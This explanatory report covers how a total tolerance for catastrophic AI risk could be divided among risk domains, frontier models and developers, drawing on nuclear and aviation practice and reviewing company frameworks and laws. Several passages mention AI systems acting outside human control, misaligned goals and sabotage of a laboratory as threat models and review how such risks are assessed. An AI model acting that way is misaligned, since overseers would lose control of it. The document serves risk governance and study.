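# Dividing a single acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk among risk domains, models and developers

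## What a societal risk tolerance is and how separate risks add up

A societal risk tolerance is the greatest total risk, over a stated period and for a stated severity of harm, that a society will accept from an activity. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants have used numerical risk limits for decades, but the idea is recent for artificial intelligence. It concerns the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and three risk domains in which harm might be catastrophic. Biological misuse means using a model to help make a biological weapon. Cyber misuse means using a model to help attack computer systems, such as those that run a power grid. Autonomy covers harm that an AI system causes by acting outside human control.

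A fairly small number of companies build these models, and each has several in use. The companies mostly judge them one model and one domain at a time. Each time, they apply a risk acceptance rule, which is a test of whether someone may take the risk of one particular thing. The thing being tested, such as a model, a reactor or a rocket launch, is the unit of acceptance. Every unit can pass its test even if their combined risk exceeds what the public would accept.

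Starting from the total means dividing it among domains, developers and models. Each model belongs to a developer, so a developer can split its share among its own models. Domains cut across both developers and models, because a single model can be dangerous in all three domains. A risk budget is a total that people treat as a quantity to share out and use up.

### What the total is a total of

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a guide for the general public from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as the chance that something adverse will happen. An appendix defines it more precisely as the probability that a particular event will occur during a stated period or result from a stated situation. "The risk of this model is 1 in 1,000" is therefore meaningless without a named event and period. It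 also matters who bears the risk. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where the national average chance of death is useless and only the figure for people who hang-glide is meaningful.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk is a "set of triplets" giving, for each thing that could go wrong, what happens, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences are. On this view, any single number summarizes the risk and loses some information. The most common summary is expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, though few people would consider them equivalent.

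Adding up expected harm of different kinds also requires a common unit. HSE considered a total for nuclear accidents, which it called "detriment", covering deaths, lost land and plant, and political disruption, each weighted by its probability. It thought such a sum would be very useful but could not see how to calculate it, since someone would have to value both a life and a national shock in the same unit. HSE instead chose one accident of considerable size as a reference point and asked how often it might happen. Anyone who adds biological, cyber and autonomy risks must make the same choice between weighting the harms against each other, which is open to dispute, and fixing a level of severity ("a catastrophe") and estimating its yearly chance. The second method is easier, but it leaves out all harm below the chosen severity. If a catastrophe starts at 1,000 deaths, two disasters of 600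 deaths each are not counted.

HSE's distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it is worth keeping. To accept a risk is to take it more or less as it is. To tolerate one is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further where possible, which in British law means until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator whose risk is below the limit may therefore still have to reduce it. Treating the limit as a budget can discourage this, because people with a budget tend to spend it.

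In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They want it expressed as probability times severity per unit of time, and they think regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process. They argue that if no regulator does, developers implicitly set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

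### One person's risk and everyone's

Regulators usually set separate limits for individual and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, such as someone living half a mile from a plant, dies from it in a year. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) says this risk should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, and treats anything under 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Safety engineers use "societal risk" to mean the risk of many people dying in one event. A societal risk tolerance is broader, covering the whole of an activity.

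Limits on individual risk do little to constrain catastrophes that could strike anybody. A hypothetical event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one person in a thousand worldwide would give each person a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is HSE's boundary for risks that hardly need attention. Among roughly eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, and the event itself would kill eight million.

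The standard tool for large accidents is the F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people against N. Suppose an industry has three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 100 years on average, one kills 100 and happens once in 1,000 years, and one kills 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 years. Events killing 10 or more then have a frequency of 0.0111 a year (all three accidents count), those killing 100 or more 0.0011, and those killing 1,000 or more 0.0001. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths, 0.3 a year. Each accident contributes a third of it, so a limit on expected deaths treats the three alike. A regulator can instead set a limit line on the graph, and can make it fall steeply enough to be much stricter on the largest accident.

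HSE set one point on such a line by judging an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not hold for a burst dam or a crush at a stadium, so applying it to AI would be rash. Regulators also disagree considerably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of a 1,000-death accident ranges from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

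### The unit matters as much as the number

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 applies to "a single major industrial activity", which a footnote explains as whatever an assessor treats as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Frequencies from different sites add up at every point on the F-N graph. If a hundred sites each sat exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident killing 50 or more people once in fifty years on average, and no site would be in breach. HSE made the same point about reactors, writing that the risk of the whole family of plants is what matters even though decisions on new plants come one at a time.

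The same wording can easily be read as a tolerance for all models together, for each developer or for each model. Campos and colleagues offer, as a sample tolerance, no more than a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If this covers all models from all developers, the total tolerated risk is 10%. But they also describe the tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities, which could suggest that each developer has its own. If eight developers each accounted for a 10% risk, and all the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be 57%. With forty models at 10% each, it would be over 98%.

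Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold must be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of harm or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller share of the overall risk. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on biological risk alone is therefore looser than the same limit on all three domains together.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. (The probabilities in this example and those below are illustrative and deliberately large.) The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, however the two models are connected. Over many years, the total count is the first model's count plus the second's, so the average total is the sum of the two averages, whether or not the bad years coincide. The same is true of expected harm in deaths or money, as long as the total harm is the sum of the separate harms.

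The chance of at least one catastrophe behaves differently. Adding 10% and 10% counts twice any year in which both models cause one, so the true figure is the sum minus the chance of both. It can therefore never exceed the sum. For *n* risks with yearly chances $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$P(\text{at least one}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

If the risks are independent, meaning that one event makes the others neither likelier nor less likely, there is an exact formula. The chance that the first source stays quiet is $1-p_1$, the chance that all of them do is the product of such terms, and the rest is the chance of trouble:

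$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

For the two models this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The table sets it beside the extreme cases.

| How the two risks are connected | At least one | Both | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same year | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% | 0.2 |
| They always strike together | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |

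For the same individual probabilities, risks that tend to strike together produce more years with no catastrophe and more years with several. The usual reason is what engineers call a common cause, a single fault or event that makes several supposedly separate things fail at once. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, so a regulator who looks only at that chance would count it as an improvement. That is a poor measure if a society can recover from one catastrophe but perhaps not from three.

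### Forty models

Now suppose eight developers each have five models in use, and an acceptance rule allows each model a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe in each of the three domains. That makes 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 separate risks. If every risk is at its limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 120 × 0.001 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. If the risks are also independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.7%.

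Each developer's five models account for fifteen permissions, so it sees only a 1.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Each of its safety teams works on one domain of one model and sees only 0.1%. Nobody has broken a rule or miscalculated, yet the combined risk is 11%, which is visible only to someone who looks at all eight companies.

Dependence between failures changes the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, but not the expected number. If all forty models shared one weakness in each domain, so that they failed together or not at all, that chance would drop to about 0.3%. Each failure would involve all forty models at once, so the expected number of catastrophes would still be 0.12. The 0.3% holds only under that assumption, and the 12% is an upper bound rather than a forecast. Without knowing how the models' failures are related, we can say only that the chance of at least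 one catastrophe is between 0.1% (if all 120 risks strike together) and 12%.

The upper bound is more useful for working from a total to individual permissions. If the 120 permissions sum to no more than the total, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the total, however the risks depend on one another. To hold the whole set to 1 in 1,000 a year with equal shares, each permission would have to be about 1 in 120,000. This rule is simple and safe, but quite likely stricter than necessary if the models are much alike, and regulators have found several less crude ways to divide a total. It also requires estimates of tiny probabilities that nobody can currently make with confidence. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable, so they want such thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

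A fixed limit per unit leaves the total free to grow. In the forty-model case:

- Over ten years at the same level, the expected number of catastrophes is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is about 70%.
- With eighty models in place of forty, the yearly chance of at least one rises from 11% to about 21%.
- If use of every model grows fivefold, and the share of users with bad intentions stays the same, each permission's 1 in 1,000 could become something like 5 in 1,000. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 45%.

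Heavier use is the easiest of the three to miss, because the models themselves have not changed. An evaluation before release measures what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people ask it to do it. Airlines' rules set limits per flight-hour, so the permitted rate does not depend on traffic, but the total risk still rises as people fly more. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a natural period for measuring AI risk, since it matches the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a harm that starts with a model's help this year could fall outside the period.

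### Where adding fails

Models often don't each add a separate risk, so summing their risks can overstate the total. Suppose five companies offer equivalent models, and an attacker with any one of them has a 1 in 100 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, but no chance without one. The five models together carry a risk of 1 in 100 a year, whereas adding their individual risks would give 5 in 100.

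If one of the five models is removed, the attacker uses another and the risk stays at 1 in 100. That model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist without it, is therefore zero. The same is true of the other four, so the marginal risks sum to zero even though the total risk is 1 in 100. Measuring each model against a world with no such models instead gives each a risk of 1 in 100, and these sum to 5 in 100, five times the actual risk.

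The addition rules still hold. The chance of at least one event is 1 in 100, which is below the upper bound of 5 in 100. One can also divide the risk by which model the attacker would use. If the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the five, each model has a 1 in 500 chance of being used in a catastrophe, and those chances add up to 1 in 100. But withdrawing one model would not lower the total risk by 1 in 500, because the attacker would switch to another. A model's marginal risk is the difference in total risk with and without that model, given that the other four are available, so the five marginal risks need not add up to the total.

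The legal test for causation has the same problem. Koessler and colleagues say that a model must at least pass the "but for" test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it. If five equivalent models are available, the harm would have occurred without any one of them, so no developer would be held responsible. They do favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and with good reason, since it would be unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for every cyberattack in the world. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also concede that the baseline is unclear. It could be a world with no AI systems, with only the company's own earlier ones, or with its competitors' systems as well, including those it expects them to release.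 They warn that under the last baseline, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A model's marginal risk depends on the order of release. The first of the five models raises the risk from zero to 1 in 100, and the next four add nothing. A strict marginal rule would block the first and allow the rest, which at least appears to limit the total risk. But if the first developer may count the rival models it expects next month, its marginal risk also falls to nearly zero, and all five pass despite the 1 in 100 risk they create together.

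Real models are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose each of the five has safeguards that independently stop a given attacker 90% of the time, and the attacker tries them all. The chance that at least one fails to stop the attacker is 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%. Removing one model lowers that to 34%, so each model has a marginal effect of nearly 7 percentage points. The five effects sum to 33 points, so marginal accounting misses about a fifth of the risk, whereas with perfect substitutes it missed all of it. Marginal accounting can also overstate the risk. If an attack needs two different models, one to plan it and one to carry it out, removing either prevents it, so each model's marginal effect equals the whole risk and the two effects sum to twice the actual risk.

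The baseline for a societal total has to be a world without any of the models that the tolerance covers, and somebody has to estimate the combined risk of those models relative to that baseline. No single developer is well placed to do this, because it would need to know what its competitors' models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and whether people refused by its own model use a competitor's instead.

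## How AI companies and laws accept risk one model at a time

No government has set a limit on total catastrophic AI risk, so no institution is responsible for comparing the combined risk of all frontier models with such a limit. Companies and legislators have instead written many narrower tests, nearly all of which are for judging whether one model from one company is too dangerous in one respect.

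### What each test applies to

Much current practice follows from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks of "a model or system" would be intolerable unless reduced, and to hold back any model or system whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves. Eight companies with five models each can all keep this promise for every model, which is the forty-model case.

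To keep the promise, most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets them for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of ability, OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient.

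The framework's first version, from December 2023, did give every model an overall score, but this was just its highest score in any category. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so its overall score was medium. The highest score is a sensible guide to which safeguards a model needs, but a poor way to combine risks. A model with four medium scores would also have been rated medium overall, although its combined risk could be up to four times that of a model with only one.

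The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way, with a list of "critical capability levels" that the company checks one by one. In February 2025, the company had described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too, and added that its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the risk has really changed and announces the adjustment publicly. Both companies thus considered rivals mainly as a possible reason to loosen their own limits, and neither undertook to add its own risks to those of its rivals.

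California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets no limit on risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes and which causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model carried out a hundred separate cyberattacks that cost $50 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but no incident would meet the threshold. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office will therefore hold summaries from several companies, but the law doesn't require it to combine them. The annual report it must publish from 2027 aggregates past incidents.

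New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with critical harm starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have made a limit on acceptable risk legally binding, though it would have applied to each model separately. Lawmakers amended the act before it took effect, and it now broadly follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish frameworks.

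European rules come closest to adding up a model's separate risks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sort each systemic risk from a model, such as weapons, cyber offence or loss of control, into tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. They must then decide both whether each risk is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is. The Code leaves it to each company to describe and justify how it gets from the separate risks to the overall judgement.

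Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act has the same two-part structure for a different class of products, "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable. (Residual risk is what remains after safeguards.) Makers of medical devices have made a similar pair of judgements for years under the standard ISO 14971. The second judgement combines all the hazards of a single product. Article 9(5) does not require a provider to add up risk across its systems, or a regulator to add it up across providers.

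| Instrument | What the test applies to | Adds up kinds of risk? | Adds up one developer's models? | Adds up developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A model or system | No | No | No |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | One kind of ability in one model | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | One capability level in one model | No | No | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | A frontier model and a single incident | No | No | No |
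| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A model | Yes, by the company's own method | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | A high-risk system | Yes, by the provider's judgement | No | No |

### Anthropic's change of argument

Anthropic doesn't fit in one row of the table, because it changed what its policy is about in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable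 levels". Anthropic put no number on "acceptable", but it did take responsibility for the absolute risk of its own models, whatever other companies did.

That changed with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which argued that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, it said, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

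The argument is right to consider total risk, but whether it holds depends on how many users switch to another developer. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each have half of all use, and misuse rises in proportion to use. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be 2 in 1,000 if everyone used the careful developer's models and 10 in 1,000 if everyone used the careless one's. With use split evenly, the total is 1 + 5 = 6 in 1,000. If the careful developer withdraws and all its users switch, its own risk falls to zero but the total rises to 10 in 1,000. If none of them switch, the total falls to 5 in 1,000. The total stays the same if one in five switch, because each fifth of the careful developer's users adds 1 in 1,000 at the other company.

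The case against pausing depends on how many users, especially malicious ones, would move to another company, and on how much worse that company's safeguards are. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either. The argument also applies better to misuse than to sabotage. An attacker who wants help with a weapon can switch to another company's model. But when a laboratory stops using its own model, the risk of that model sabotaging the laboratory doesn't move to another company, so a pause removes it unless rivals use the time to build something more dangerous.

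A pause could also slow the rivals down. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the careless developer is hurrying partly because of competition from the careful one, the careful one's withdrawal lowers total risk by more than an estimate based on user numbers would show. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy of staying at the frontier, but that depends on what the industry would have done without Anthropic, which can't be checked directly.

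Anthropic also gave more practical reasons in the post that announced the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act, but the signal turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

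Politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some safeguards for later, more dangerous models looked impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, because a limit that a company redefines whenever it gets close does not restrain the company, though removing the limit might not restrain it either.

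### Two columns

Version 3.0 replaced the single set of requirements with a table. One column holds what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and another holds what it thinks the whole industry should do. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this layout, with rows for four dangers:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
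- help for well-resourced teams in developing new ones;
- misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in positions where they could do lasting damage;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI.

The table has no row for cyberattacks. The policy addresses them only indirectly, for instance where it covers the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, so even the list of risks to add up differs between companies.

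For automated research, the industry column calls for a result. A developer should make a strong argument that no user or insider, including a team backed by a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its models. The company column instead lists activities, such as ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of AI development, and internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic could do all of these and still fall short of the result. It expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will keep meeting the industry standard for known weapons and misaligned systems. It states no such expectation for new weapons and automated research, where the damage could be greatest.

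Even the industry column doesn't set a limit on total risk. In each recommendation, Anthropic says what "a frontier developer" should show about its own systems, usually that they don't make anyone "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Even if every developer met that standard, their combined risk could be significant. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant developers and decide whose arguments are adequate. Those third parties could add up the developers' risks, but Anthropic doesn't propose that they do so.

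### When Anthropic would still stop

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay its own work. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, and delay until it does. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

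In a third case, between these two, rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to any delay in this case. This is the situation in the collective-action argument, and quite possibly the actual one. A single careless company is enough to stop the second commitment from applying to everyone else. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it has since delayed work voluntarily, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it has only said it would consider.

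Conditional promises could let all developers be careful without losing ground to competitors, if each promised to be as careful as the others and could verify what the others did. But developers could also keep these promises by all being careless, which Koessler and colleagues feared would happen if competitors' models were used as a baseline.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and wants to proceed partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it did to alert the public and press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must both approve the report. None of the frameworks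 and laws in the table has a company judge the whole industry's risk. But Anthropic has to make that judgement only if it intends to proceed despite a high industry risk, and a high total does not by itself forbid anything.

### What the Risk Reports add up

The clearest step towards adding up risk across models is the Risk Report, a new kind of document that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers roughly all of the company's models instead of just one. It includes every model that Anthropic has released to the public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also includes models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

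Anthropic's policy requires the company to state the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy describes the threat-by-threat analysis in some detail, but its only sentence on the overall assessment says that the company will provide one. It sets no maximum for the overall risk and gives no method for combining the risks from individual threats.

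Anthropic (2026) says, on the web page where it tracks changes to the policy, that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes the second report, which rates four threat models. Misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", and automated research stayed at "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before. Nobody can add up these ratings without knowing where "low" ends. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company combines some risks within a single danger, since the misalignment chapter assesses specific pathways to harm and then the overall risk.

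In the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the accepted risk was higher than the company believed. If a regulator had used the earlier rating to set Anthropic's share of a total risk limit, the real risk would have exceeded that share without anyone knowing.

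The timing of reports leaves other gaps. Between reports, Anthropic must analyse a newly released model separately if it is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Several models each about as capable as the last would not meet that condition, nor would a surge in the use of an old one. The August report describes the situation on 15 July. In the newsletter review *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

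### A threshold that no model has crossed

A case from November 2026 fits badly with the policy's practice of assessing one model at a time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a 10 November filing to America's financial regulator in which Anthropic says it has met its automated-research threshold. The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

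Both statements can be true because Anthropic had changed what the threshold measures. In Version 3.0, the test was whether *a model* could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with still more acceleration likely to follow. Testing one model before release can't establish a company's rate of progress across successive models, so for this danger it makes sense to assess more than a single model.

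The appendix on delays and the rule that requires outside review still refer to "highly capable" models, and it is unclear whether a company that has met the threshold by expectation has a highly capable model yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

The judgment was close even for people with access to the data. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the November decision as METR checked the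 August one.

At the end of that month Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that he had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. He also outlined a law that, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. A regulator with those powers would see every developer's assessments, which no company does now. It would still decide on one model or training run at a time, unless legislators also set a total level of risk to compare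 them with.

### What reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have mostly examined whether companies' judgements about individual risks hold up. METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. One of the risks in any total was therefore less certain than the label "very low" suggested, though the finding doesn't show that the risk was high.

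Anthropic's rules make it possible that no outside reviewer assesses the total risk. The company may give different sections of a Risk Report to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This makes sense when sections need different expertise, such as biology and computer science. But the reviewer of the biology section may then have no view on the sabotage section, and neither reviewer may judge whether the two risks are acceptable together. Anthropic does say that it wants reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk.

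In July 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded the companies' frameworks, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Later that year a SaferAI team led by Lily Stelling scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, with results between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Among other gaps, the team found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

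These percentages measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also come from the same group as the framework by Campos and colleagues, who want tolerances in numbers, so a company that thinks honest numbers are impossible would score badly for saying so. The grades also predate Version 3.0. Still, the gap is easy to confirm from the texts. A company that hasn't stated how much risk it accepts from each danger can't give a total for four dangers, and a regulator can't add up the risk accepted by eight such companies.

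The closest thing so far to an assessment across developers is an outside report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It describes a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed only one kind of risk, that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating outside human control. Still, one report covering four developers is an advance on four separate reports, and it shows that competitors will share some sensitive information with a common reviewer.

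## Airliners: one accident rate divided among a hundred failures

Aviation regulators approve one aircraft design at a time, much as AI companies judge one model at a time. But they set the limit for each dangerous failure, one in a billion per flight hour, by dividing up a total. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) derives this limit in guidance published alongside its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the limit's history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough.

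The binding rule requires any "catastrophic failure condition" to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures help cause and that endangers or hampers the aircraft or the people aboard. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the regulators' guidance on what "extremely improbable" means, not from the rule itself.

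### From one in a million to one in a billion

EASA starts from the accident record, in which serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes occurred about once per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. EASA considered it reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so it capped all system-caused serious accidents together at that rate.

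That ceiling is hard to use, because nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft numerically and combined the results. EASA's guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

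The same derivation, with the same "arbitrarily", appears in an older European text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*.

The FAA traces the numbers to the British regulators who certified Concorde. Their 1960s standard capped the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions at one in ten million per hour and set no limit for any single condition. During certification they found that analysing every hazard to check the combined probability was onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and limited each to a probability of one in a billion per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

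Each step matches the regulators' texts, but the steps have different kinds of support. The one-in-a-million accident rate and the one-tenth share attributed to aircraft systems are rough readings of the accident record, while the figure of a hundred failures was chosen for convenience. The total is the level of harm aviation was already causing, which regulators chose not to exceed, and the derivation does not consider what risk passengers would have accepted.

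The shares can be added back together whether or not the failures are related, because each is an expected rate. The regulators define the average probability per flight hour as the expected number of times a condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the hours they fly.

### What the division depends on

Aviation regulators can divide a total accident rate because they have a list of failures to divide it among. A manufacturer goes through the aircraft's functions, works out what would happen if each one failed, and grades the results by severity. One entry might be an artificial horizon, which shows pilots the aircraft's pitch and roll, giving a badly wrong reading without warning. EASA generally counts an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous, and wants it to be "extremely remote", meaning a probability of no more than about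 one in ten million per flight hour. Many faults can lead to the same failure condition, so the list is much shorter than a list of parts that can break. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, because users keep finding new uses for it.

The calculation also relies on data from aircraft in service. Airliners had flown enough for regulators to measure a rate of one serious accident per million hours, and manufacturers know how often many components fail. An event expected once in a billion hours is too rare to measure this way, since a thousand aircraft flying 2,500 hours a year each would take 400 years to log that many hours. Engineers instead calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts.

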